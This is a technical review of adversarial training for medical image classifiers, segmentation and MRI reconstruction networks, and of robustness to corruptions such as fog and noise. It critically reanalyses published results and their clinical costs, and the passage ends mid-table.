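Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, reported that the loss can disappear if a network treats clean and attacked images differently. Their method changes batch normalisation, which rescales each internal value z of a network:

output = γ · (z − μ) / σ + b

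During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z over the current batch of images, and the network learns γ and b. When it classifies new images, the network normally replaces μ and σ with averages saved from training.

Attacked images produce different internal values from clean ones. If a unit averages 2 on clean images and 4 on attacked ones, normalising both with a shared mean of 3 makes the typical clean value negative and the typical attacked value positive. Han and colleagues gave the network two sets of normalisation values, one for each kind of image, and shared all other weights. Each training step passed a batch of clean images through the clean path, attacked the same images with ten steps of PGD, passed the attacked versions through the other path and added the two losses. The attack budget was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3/255.

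The experiments used 191,027 chest X-rays, about 3,000 slices from knee MRI scans and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans. Ordinary adversarial training clearly lowered AUC on the small MRI and CT datasets and lowered it less on the X-rays. Adversarial training with two paths gave an AUC that did not differ significantly from that of normal training on any of the three datasets.

The X-ray test was too small to rule out a modest loss. It had 202 scans, and the researchers required p < 0.001 for significance. If 20 of the 202 patients had a disease, an AUC of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.05, although comparing two models on the same scans removes some of this noise. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the two-path model was close to the normal one overall but slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. Adversarial training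 also made pneumonia detection worse and less stable, perhaps because only 2.4% of the training images showed pneumonia.

A larger problem is choosing which path to use, because nobody knows in advance which images an attacker has altered. The article's main text gives no rule for choosing. It attributes the preserved accuracy to the clean path and the robustness to the other, so a hospital may not get both at once. Sending every scan through the clean path should keep the accuracy, but the main figures do not show how well that path withstands an attack. Hou and Liu's network has the same problem, and a component that sorted the images first would itself be open to attack, as the one in the object-detection defence AARD was.

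In a second study, *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell three types of kidney cancer apart on tissue slides. The extra path added no robustness, and clean AUC was 0.946 with it, compared with 0.954 after ordinary adversarial training.

### What radiologists thought of the explanations

Han and colleagues had another reason to recommend adversarial training. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a model's loss, and doctors may trust a model more if those pixels lie on the disease. Six radiologists rated 100 maps per type of scan, from 0 (no link to the disease) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous one):

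| Scans | Normal training | Adversarial, one path | Adversarial, two paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, but on this scale 2 means a doubtful link and 3 a definite partial one, so even the best maps averaged below a definite link. Extra training images do not explain the gain, since a single radiologist rated maps from models trained with random noise at 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training. Han and colleagues leave open whether such maps improve diagnosis. A map that looks random may also come from an accurate model, since Mouton and colleagues found that patterns people cannot interpret still predict the diagnosis.

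### Retraining against one pattern for every image

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image, so it takes less computation to use. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, built such patterns against an Inception V3 network for skin photographs, retinal OCT scans and chest X-rays, then used adversarial training to try to make the network less vulnerable to them.

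Each round of retraining began with ten patterns made against the current network. The researchers left half of the training images clean, added one of the ten patterns at random to each of the others, and trained for five more epochs. They then built a new pattern against the retrained network and measured how many test images changed their predicted class. After five rounds, the results were:

| Images | Predictions changed, before | Predictions changed, after |
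|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 70.2% | 13.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Skin photographs | 92.2% | 82.1% |

Accuracy on clean test images did not change. Only the retinal result is a clear success, though the network still misread about 40% of healthy retinas as diseased. Healthy retinas made up a quarter of the test set, so these misreadings account for about 10 of the remaining 13 percentage points.

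The X-ray result is worse than the 46.7% rate suggests. The test set contained equal numbers of healthy and pneumonia images, and after retraining, the pattern made the network call most images healthy. If the network called every image healthy, only about half of its predictions would change, so at a rate of 46.7% it could miss most cases of pneumonia.

The strength of the patterns may explain part of the difference between the datasets, since retraining worked best on retinal scans, where the patterns were weakest. Hirano and colleagues limited each pattern to a percentage of the average image's ℓ2 norm. Spread evenly over an image of 299 by 299 pixels, a pattern at this limit changes each colour value by roughly 7 of 255 steps in skin photographs, 5 or fewer in X-rays and 3 or fewer in retinal scans.

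Adversarial training did better against patterns designed to produce one chosen diagnosis. On retinal scans and X-rays, the share of images given the attacker's chosen class fell from about 95% to the share the network would assign to that class without an attack. About 30% of skin photographs were still labeled melanoma, correctly or not, compared with about 10% without an attack.

### Smaller networks and vision transformers

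A hospital that lacks the resources for adversarial training might instead choose a network that is more resistant to attacks. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, recommend the simplest network that is accurate enough. Among normally trained networks, a plain one with five convolution layers scored 96.43% on clean chest X-rays and 88.37% under PGD with a budget of 1. ResNet-50 scored 96.90% on the clean X-rays but only 0.83% under the same attack.

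The plain network is "simplest" in having the fewest layers, not the fewest weights, as its last convolution alone has about 6.4 million weights. Its large filters and repeated pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, may matter more than its size. The study used only FGSM and PGD, so a stronger or gradient-free attack might lower the 88.37%.

After adversarial training, model size had no consistent effect on accuracy or robustness. On X-rays, the small ResNet-8 lost 3 points of clean accuracy and was the most robust of the four ResNets. On retinal scans, ResNet-50 was the most accurate and the most robust, while clean accuracy fell to 78.12% for ResNet-8 and 62.77% for ResNet-32. These results seem to come from single training runs, and the accuracy loss varies so much that it probably reflects unstable training as well as a real trade-off.

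Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues argue for a different design. Most medical classifiers are convolutional networks, which build up an image from local patterns, while a vision transformer divides it into patches and relates each patch to all the others. The table gives AUC for kidney cancer types on slides from 249 patients at a hospital that had supplied no training data. PGD used budgets of 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015:

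| Network and training | Clean | Low budget | Medium budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, normal | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ResNet, adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer, normal | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Vision transformer, adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

With normal training, vision transformers resisted attacks much better than ResNet. An adversarially trained ResNet, however, beat the normally trained transformer at every attack budget and lost only 0.006 of clean AUC. The paper concludes that pathology should rely on vision transformers because they are inherently robust, but for this task its results support adversarial training over a change of architecture.

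Two types of stomach cancer were harder to distinguish, and adversarial training reduced clean AUC more, from 0.782 to 0.754 for ResNet. Under the strongest attack, the normally trained ResNet had an AUC of 0.000, meaning the attack had completely reversed its ranking of patients, while the adversarially trained one had an AUC of 0.595.

The transformers' advantage also depends on a small attack budget. At a budget of 0.1, PGD changed the normal transformer's answer on 61% of image tiles and the normal ResNet's on 64%. Many newer pathology systems build on large transformers trained on millions of slides, and *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* warns that attackers can exploit the mechanism these models use to relate image patches to one another.

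### Do weak attacks explain the missing cost?

The studies with little or no loss of accuracy also trained against the weakest attacks. The next table arranges the results by training budget. The tumour figures are AUC values from Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, the MedMNIST figures are balanced accuracies from Mouton and colleagues, and the ResNet-50 figures are accuracies from Rodriguez and colleagues:

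| Task | Training budget, in steps of 255 | Normal training, clean | Adversarial training, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney tumours, ResNet | 0.4 | 0.960 | 0.954 |
| Stomach tumours, ResNet | 0.4 | 0.782 | 0.754 |
| Skin photographs, ResNet-50 | 1 | 95.2% | 89.6% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 3 | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Tissue slides, PathMNIST | 4 | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Retinal scans, OctMNIST | 4 | 82.9% | 72.6% |
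| Retinal scans, ResNet-50 | 10 | 95.2% | 88.7% |

An ordinary image file stores colour values as whole numbers, so saving the altered slide would round away an attack with a budget of 0.4 steps. The attacker would need to change the image after the software had loaded it. A model can learn to ignore such changes and still use most of the faint patterns in the image.

Han and colleagues used a budget of about 1.3 steps. Training at budgets this small lowered the accuracy of Hou and Liu's network by only about 1 to 2 points on CIFAR-10. A loss of that size would be hard to detect on 202 X-rays, so the two normalisation paths may not be the only reason accuracy was preserved.

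In the study by Hirano and colleagues, the kind of attack matters more than its size. A network can resist a few patterns shared across images without giving up every fragile feature, which may be how the retinal model became more robust without losing accuracy. The skin model kept its accuracy because it gained almost no robustness. Half of its training images were clean, as were half of those used to train the segmentation models that Halmosi and colleagues found to have no real protection. Hirano and colleagues did not test whether the retrained networks resisted attacks made for individual images.

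Weak attacks explain only part of the results. ResNet-50 lost more than 5 points on skin photographs at a budget of 1 step, but less than 7 points on retinal scans at a budget of 10. The training attack in that study was also weaker than its budget suggests. It ran for five to seven iterations of a tenth of the budget each, so a colour value could move at most 70% of the budget from its starting point. The published clean accuracies also need checking, because the averages for skin photographs and retinal scans agree to two decimal places for all four normally trained ResNets. One set is probably a copying error.

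### Larger images

Among more recent work, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, used mammograms of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which is much closer to clinical practice than MedMNIST. They compared normal training with six other methods, including their own, RTDA. Its loss combines the ordinary loss on an attacked image with a penalty for disagreement between the outputs on the clean image, the attacked image and a version with altered contrast:

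L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · JSD( f(x), f(g(x)), f(x + δ) )

Here g changes the contrast, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

On mammograms, RTDA was more robust than every other method up to an attack budget of 8 and did not reduce clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training improved robustness over normal training by no more than 5 points at most budgets. None of the methods that trained on attacked images lost clean accuracy on smaller chest X-rays, but both RTDA and plain adversarial training did on ultrasound.

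The mammogram models were trained with a perturbation budget of only 0.15. The paper does not state the unit clearly, but it cannot be a per-pixel limit on a scale from 0 to 1, because the X-ray budget of 2 would exceed the whole scale. If the budget is an ℓ2 norm on that scale, 0.15 spread evenly over a mammogram changes each pixel by about 0.04 of one step on the 0–255 intensity scale. If it is a per-pixel limit on the 0–255 scale, each pixel changes by at most 0.15 of a step. Both changes are so small that the lack of accuracy loss is unsurprising.

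Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suspect that high resolution itself makes attacks harder, because even the normal model stayed above 50% accuracy up to a budget of 5. But guessing gives 50% in a balanced two-class test. A fixed ℓ2 budget also allows less change per pixel, on average, as the number of pixels grows. If the limit is instead fixed per pixel, the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues implies that higher resolution should make attacks easier, since many tiny changes add up to a larger one. A fair test would hold the limit per pixel constant, train the same network at several resolutions and attack it with more than the 20-step PGD used here.

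Newer attacks do not always stay within such limits. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses an image generator to produce realistic altered X-rays, then retrains the classifier on both the original and generated images. This defence has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' retraining on stored road images. The image generator could also change the visible signs of disease, which would make the original label wrong.

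### What a loss of sensitivity means in screening

In screening, a few points of accuracy can affect many people. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Suppose that a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. Suppose also that sensitivity and specificity are both 96.9% for a normal model and 89.9% for an adversarially trained one, which are the accuracies of ResNet-50 on chest X-rays in the study by Rodriguez and colleagues. If the model decides alone, the results are:

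| | Normal model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people found | 97 | 90 |
| Sick people missed | 3 | 10 |
| Healthy people sent for further tests | 307 | 1,000 |

The adversarially trained model misses 7 more sick people than the normal model and flags almost 700 more healthy people for further tests. About one in twelve of its positive results is correct, compared with about one in four for the normal model.

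A clinic that could not handle the extra tests might raise the score required for a positive result. If the model's scores for sick and healthy people follow two bell curves of equal width, keeping false alarms at 307 would reduce the number of sick people found from 90 to about 75. The model would then miss about 25 instead of 3.

Adversarial training could still prevent missed cases if attackers were hiding disease. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 61% accuracy at a budget of 10, while the normal one fell below 1% at a budget of only 1. If those figures also hold for sensitivity, and the clinic accepts the extra false alarms, the adversarially trained model finds more sick people only when attackers hide more than about 10 of the 100 cases. The fraud that Finlayson and colleagues describe would more often make a healthy person look sick, because a clinic earns money by treating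 disease. The insurer would then benefit most from the robust model, while patients would be harmed by the missed diagnoses.

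## Experiments on medical segmentation and image reconstruction

A segmentation model outlines an organ or tumour, and doctors may plan radiotherapy from that outline. A reconstruction network produces the scan itself from the scanner's raw measurements. When a classifier gives a wrong diagnosis, a radiologist can still look at the scan, but a radiologist who sees only a reconstruction network's output cannot notice a lesion that the network has erased. In both tasks, the most dangerous error is losing or inventing a small lesion, which barely changes the usual scores.

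Most segmentation studies report the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's and the doctors' outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. If the model marks 120 pixels, the doctors marked 80 and the two outlines share 60, Dice is 120/200, or 0.6. The IoU of the same outlines is 60/140, or 0.43, so Dice scores look better than IoU scores for the same segmentation.

### Organs and tumours

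In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) used the ten tasks of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of 2,633 CT and MRI volumes. They trained their network, ROG, on each task with clean images and again with "free" adversarial training at a perturbation limit of 8/255. They then attacked both versions with AutoAttack, extended to three-dimensional scans.

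Adversarial training generally raised Dice under attack, and on most tasks it did not greatly reduce Dice on clean images. The gains were larger for big structures, such as the liver, and clearly bounded ones, such as the left atrium of the heart. Small tumours therefore seem to benefit least, as do small objects in street scenes. In one example with an attack at 8/255, a liver tumour disappeared from the output of nnU-Net, the normally trained network that won the Decathlon, while ROG's outlines hardly changed.

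On clean scans, ROG averaged a Dice score of 0.69 over the ten tasks, compared with 0.75 for nnU-Net. On the worst task, ROG scored 0.36 and nnU-Net scored 0.69. Much of this gap probably comes from the design, since ROG is a single small network and nnU-Net combines several models, but a hospital that chose ROG over nnU-Net would still lose the full difference in accuracy.

The robustness figures are probably too high. The gradient attacks ran for only five steps in the main test, while Croce and colleagues' test for ordinary photographs uses 300. FAB, one of AutoAttack's four parts, found no adversarial examples. The scores also depend on the choice of attack. Averaged over all tasks and budgets, the normally trained ROG scored 0.48 under ordinary PGD and 0.30 under AutoAttack's improved version of PGD.

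Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, report higher scores on lung nodules in CT scans. Their network, LNG-SWR, adds random noise to its internal features during training and filters out fine diagonal detail, which is especially sensitive to noise. The table gives Dice in percent under two PGD attacks:

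| Network and training | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, normal | 37.6 | 76.9 |
| U-Net, adversarial | 76.3 | 83.7 |
| LNG-SWR, normal | 69.5 | 82.2 |
| LNG-SWR, adversarial | 87.1 | 87.2 |

The normally trained LNG-SWR scores 87.3 on clean images, so the last row implies that attacks do almost no harm after adversarial training. That would be a far better result than any other in medical segmentation, and it is more likely that the attack did not work properly. Testing the model against PGD with more steps and a gradient-free attack would help show which explanation is right.

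The experiment also made the nodules easy to find, because Lu and colleagues cropped each image to the nodule plus a 10-pixel margin and enlarged the crop to 128 by 128 pixels. A nodule 10 pixels wide becomes about 43 pixels wide, and the network never has to search a whole lung for it. A high Dice score on such crops is weak evidence that the network would find a small nodule in a full scan.

Other studies disagree about how adversarial training affects robustness and clean accuracy. In *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019), attacks lowered Dice by up to 65%, and adversarial training protected less well than distillation, which trains a second network to copy the first one's probabilities. In *Deep Learning-based Multi-Organ CT Segmentation with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), Pan, Lo and colleagues added single-step adversarial noise to a network's internal features,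 and clean Dice rose by 0.003 to 0.055, depending on the organ. This gain agrees with what Tsipras and colleagues found for small training sets, which are common in medicine.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports that adversarial training made a network much more robust and preserved its ability to find low-contrast objects in CT images. This can hold only if the perturbation budget is smaller than the objects' contrast, since a larger budget would let an attacker erase them.

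### Turning an MRI scan into a CT image

Radiotherapy planning normally needs a CT scan. Image synthesis produces an artificial one from an MRI scan and spares the patient a second examination. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *RobMedNAS*, trained a U-Net for this task on scans of the brain and skull, and tested it on seven patients. They computed Dice by comparing the regions of bone and soft tissue in the artificial and real CT images. They also report the mean absolute error, which is the average difference in brightness between the two images, so lower is better:

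| Region and measure | Normal, clean | Normal, attacked | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone, Dice | 0.786 | 0.539 | 0.775 | 0.742 |
| Soft tissue, Dice | 0.921 | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.900 |
| Bone, error | 27 | 50 | 29 | 32 |
| Soft tissue, error | 21 | 29 | 25 | 26 |
| Whole brain, error | 44 | 75 | 51 | 54 |

Adversarial training raised Dice under attack by about 0.2 for bone and 0.06 for soft tissue, and lowered clean Dice by only about 0.01 for each. However, brightness error on clean scans rose by 19% in soft tissue and 16% in the whole brain. Dice changes little because a pixel can have the wrong brightness and still fall within the range that counts as soft tissue. For soft tissue, adversarial training breaks even when about 18% of scans are attacked if measured by Dice, and about 57% if measured by brightness error.

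The attack was also weak, with a single FGSM step and a budget of 0.06 standard deviations of the scan's brightness. For a photograph whose standard deviation is a quarter of the brightness scale, the usual budget of 8/255 would be about 0.13 on this measure. The network had trained on the same attack at a larger budget of 0.2, and about half of its training examples were clean images. Halmosi and colleagues found that road-scene models trained on such a mixture had no real robustness when attacked properly.

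Catastrophic overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the network kept high scores at ten FGSM budgets from 0.02 to 0.2. The small drop in Dice may therefore be real, but measuring how much robustness the network gained in return would require a multi-step attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PGD or AutoAttack might be more effective.

The paper instead proposes searching for a naturally robust architecture. Without adversarial training, the best one scored 0.782 on bone in clean images and 0.712 under attack. However, the researchers picked it from 15 candidates by its robustness on the same seven test patients, so these scores are probably too high.

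### Training an MRI network to keep small features

An MRI scanner measures how strongly each spatial frequency, from broad shapes to fine detail, is present in the image. The full set of measurements, called k-space, takes a long time to collect. A scan accelerated four times collects about a quarter of it, and a network reconstructs the image from those measurements. Networks trained to minimise the average error can reconstruct images well and still omit a small tear in the cartilage.

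Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, trained networks on the features they were most likely to lose. In an ordinary attack, the added change is faint and the network should ignore it. Here the change is a small visible mark, and the network should reproduce it. During training, the program places random marks in a knee scan, simulates the accelerated measurement and selects the mark that the network reconstructs worst. The network then learns from the loss

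L_image + 10 · NMSE(mark)

The first term is the usual loss for the whole image. The second is the squared error in the mark and a five-pixel border around it, divided by the squared brightness of the true image in that region. The border matters because a mark can also be lost by blending into its surroundings.

For the test, the researchers tried 11 marks of ten pixels each in every image and recorded whether the network lost the worst one. They compared a U-Net with I-RIM, which had won a public competition for reconstructing such scans:

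| Network and acceleration | Images with a lost mark, normal training | Images with a lost mark, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, 4 times | 88.9% | 3.4% |
| U-Net, 8 times | 93.0% | 13.4% |
| I-RIM, 4 times | 10.6% | 0.01% |
| I-RIM, 8 times | 91.0% | 2.9% |

At fourfold acceleration, the U-Net preserved even the worst of 11 marks in 11.1% of images before adversarial training and in 97% after it. If losses were independent, these figures would mean that the original network lost each mark about 18% of the time and the retrained network about 0.3% of the time. More than 99% of the marks were still detectable in the reduced measurements, so the networks had failed to use available information.

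The usual quality scores were nearly the same for both networks, even though the normal U-Net often lost small marks and the retrained one rarely did. SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which 1 is a perfect match, was 0.721 for the normal U-Net and 0.719 for the retrained one. Worst-case training therefore barely reduced SSIM, but SSIM did not reflect the improvement in preserving small marks.

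The training helped much less with real lesions than with artificial marks. A radiologist marked cartilage damage, bone marrow lesions and other abnormalities in the scans, and a classifier then looked for them in patches of the reconstructed images. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels and fourfold acceleration, it detected 89.7% of abnormal patches from the normal U-Net and 90.2% from the retrained one. The share missed therefore fell from 10.3% to 9.8%, which matches the 4.8% reduction in missed features reported in the abstract if that figure is relative. The U-Net's improvement was not statistically significant, and I-RIM did slightly worse after the training.

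Training the U-Net with real lesions instead of artificial marks helped it more. With larger patches and eightfold acceleration, the classifier's sensitivity rose from 60.1% to 67.9%, compared with 62.0% for artificial marks, but the classifier also produced more false alarms. The U-Net trained with real lesions still lost artificial marks in 93% of images. Robustness to one therefore did not transfer to the other, and the marks used in training need to resemble the lesions that doctors look for.

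### Invented features

A reconstruction network can also add false features to an image. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) cites a clinical report of a network that inserted a false cartilage lesion into an MRI scan. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, produced such errors on purpose. Their attack searches for a tiny change to the measurements that makes a white line appear in the middle of the reconstructed image and leaves the rest unchanged.

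One paper tested adversarial attacks on a U-Net and a stronger network, VarNet, using knee and brain scans. Simple reconstructions of the altered measurements looked the same as before, while the networks' outputs changed noticeably. Standard quality scores overlapped too much to separate reliable reconstructions from those with invented detail. The paper suggests adversarial training as a remedy but does not test it.

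The experiment by Buğday and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that ordinary noise could easily cause hallucinations, because the attack used 150 steps to find a harmful pattern that random noise would almost never match. *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022) found that adversarial noise about as strong as a scanner's thermal noise can degrade the reconstruction of diseased regions, but that noise was also chosen to do harm. Its finding that very small rotations can have similar effects is more worrying, because patients move during scans.

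### Why random noise can replace an attack

Jittering adds fresh random noise to the measurements at every training step, and takes hardly more computation than normal training. Random noise gave the digit classifiers of Goodfellow and colleagues almost no protection. But Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) proved in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* that jittering can work as well as adversarial training for removing noise from images.

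The proof covers a simple case in which the true images vary in only some of the possible directions. The best linear denoiser discards everything outside those directions and multiplies the rest by a factor α between 0 and 1. An attack e within those directions adds α · e to the output, so adversarial training lowers α. The error from random noise also grows with α, so jittering lowers α too. With the right amount of noise, jittering gives exactly the same α as adversarial training.

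Greater robustness still costs accuracy in this model. If the signal has an energy (average squared size) of 1 and the measurement noise within its directions has energy s, the clean error of the best robust denoiser is

s / (1 + s − ε²)

With s = 0.1, protecting against an attack of energy ε² = 0.3 raises the error from 0.091 to 0.125, an increase of 38%, and lowers the factor α from 0.91 to 0.73. Jittering reaches the same α with random noise whose energy within the signal's directions is 0.26. But random noise spreads over all directions, so if the signal occupies a tenth of them, the total energy must be 2.6, almost nine times that of the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues limited their noise to the size of the attack, which may be one reason the noise failed.

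The equivalence between jittering and adversarial training does not hold for deblurring and accelerated MRI, where the measurements capture some directions much more weakly than others and a network has to amplify the weak ones. An attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in the direction that the network amplifies most, while the random noise used in jittering is spread equally across all directions. In experiments with U-Nets, jittering matched adversarial training for denoising. For deblurring and fourfold accelerated MRI, it made the networks more robust than normal training did, but less robust than adversarial training did.

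Jittering also tended to produce smoother images than adversarial training at larger budgets. A smoother scan may have a low average error and still be worse for diagnosis, because smoothing removes small, faint details first.

Noise can also make segmentation more robust. When Lu and colleagues added it to the internal features of a network that outlines thyroid nodules, Dice under an ℓ∞ attack rose from 50.2% to 62.8%, while Dice on clean images fell by only 0.3 points.

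### Finding the lesions that averages hide

As with pedestrians in street scenes, a good score on a large object can hide an error on a small one. If a model outlines a tumour of 10,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) perfectly, its Dice score is still 0.995 if it misses a second tumour of 100 voxels or marks one that does not exist. Either error could change the patient's treatment.

Averaging over patients also hides errors. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) reports a mean clean Dice of 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.20. A model that scored 0.80 on 95% of images and missed the nodule completely on the other 5% would have the same mean, with a standard deviation of 0.17. A mean of 0.76 could also come from outlines that are all slightly inaccurate, which would be much less dangerous.

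A better test would report, for each lesion size and level of contrast, the share of real lesions found and the number of false ones per scan, before and after adversarial training. The attacks should target individual lesions, since an attack that maximises the total error may mostly affect large organs. *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep-learning segmentation model* comes closer to such a test for head and neck cancer by relating each patient's loss of Dice to the tumour's volume and shape.

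For reconstruction, researchers could add realistic lesions of known size to the raw measurements and ask several radiologists to find them without knowing which network produced each image. Scans without lesions would show how often a network produces a false one. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) also suggests giving doctors a map of possible hallucinations with each scan. The map would need the same test, because it helps only if it marks false lesions and not real ones.

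## Tests under weather, image-quality and scanner changes

Fog, a worn camera or a new scanner can make a model fail without an attack. Such changes are far more common than attacks, so adversarial training would be easier to justify if it also protected against them. It helps with noise, blur and compression, but usually makes results worse in simulated fog and low contrast. Other kinds of training tend to help more with the same accuracy on clean images.

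Most of this evidence comes from synthetic corruption, which adds effects such as noise, blur or fog to ordinary test images. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C use 15 types of corruption at five severity levels. A natural shift is a real change in the source or conditions of the images, such as a different city, season, hospital or scanner. Natural shifts are closer to what happens in deployment, but they change many things at once, which makes the results harder to explain.

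### Why noise and fog have opposite effects

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies forming the broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies forming fine texture. Random noise adds a lot of fine detail, while fog and low contrast mainly alter the broad pattern. On this account, adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on broad patterns.

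The table gives their accuracies for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10-C. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations. The researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test includes them:

| Test images | Normal training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
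| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

The adversarially trained model is 9 points less accurate than the normal one on clean images and 17 points less accurate in fog, so its lower clean accuracy explains only about half of the gap in fog. The contrast result is weaker evidence of harm, because the 5-point gap there is smaller than the gap on clean images.

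Whether adversarial training helps on average depends on how the errors are averaged. The adversarially trained model has higher average accuracy than the normal model but a worse mean corruption error, at 108 compared with 100. This measure divides a model's error on each corruption by the normal model's error and averages the ratios. Fog raises the score considerably because the error rate in fog rose from 10% to 27%.

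To test the explanation, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the images. The adversarially trained model withstood high frequencies much better than the normal model but did slightly worse at the very lowest. When they used noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the normal model's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one. Placing a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network had a similar effect without any adversarial examples. With the filter, accuracy rose under noise and blur but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog.

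Dependence on broad patterns does not fully explain the problem. If it did, training on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog should have helped, but it lowered accuracy in the densest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns, because natural images consist mostly of broad patterns. Fog may also do harm more directly by reducing contrast. If contrast falls to 30% of its original level, an edge of 20 brightness steps shrinks to 6, fewer than the 8 that adversarial training commonly teaches a network to ignore.

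Later work has kept the main finding but added complications. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) describes the bias towards low frequencies as inherent in ordinary adversarial training, and adds a module that helps the network use fine detail. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that models for tasks that depend on texture often rely on low-frequency shortcuts, which fog disrupts. Removing the low frequencies improved accuracy on shifted images by up to 40%. Recognising tissue on a slide may also depend on texture. If so, adversarial training could push a model towards the patterns most likely to fail. Frequency does not explain every shift. *Models Out of Line* (2022), which also studied how models respond to different frequencies, found no single measure that predicts robustness across all the shifts it examined.

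### Smaller budgets work better

Adversarial training can improve accuracy on corrupted images when the attacks used in training are small. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tested ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10-C. A normally trained model scored 74.6%, one trained against attacks of size 8/255 scored 73.8%, and one trained at 1/255 scored 82.7%. Training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.3%. It also narrowed the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on corrupted images from 16.6% to 10.8%. Many researchers had concluded that adversarial training does not help with corrupted images, but Kireev and colleagues pointed out that earlier tests had used models trained against large attacks.

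The best budget varies with the corruption. These are the accuracies for different ℓ2 budgets:

| Corruption | Normal training | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
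| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

A budget of 0.1, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about half a step. Training against worst-case changes of this size protects well against the test's Gaussian noise, even though the noise is 22 to 53 times as large. Accuracy in fog and low contrast is lower than with normal training at every budget, even the smallest tested, 0.01. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy falls by 11 points in fog and 13 in low contrast but only 1.5 on clean images, so a general loss of accuracy cannot explain the larger drops.

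### Data augmentation at equal clean accuracy

Data augmentation trains a model on images altered by ordinary transformations, with no search for the worst case. Kireev and colleagues compared it with adversarial training on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, where several methods reached nearly the same clean accuracy. AugMix blends several altered copies of each image, and its stronger version adds a penalty when the model's answers on those copies differ. Stylised training replaces the texture of the images with that of paintings:

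| Training | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.6% | 47.5% |
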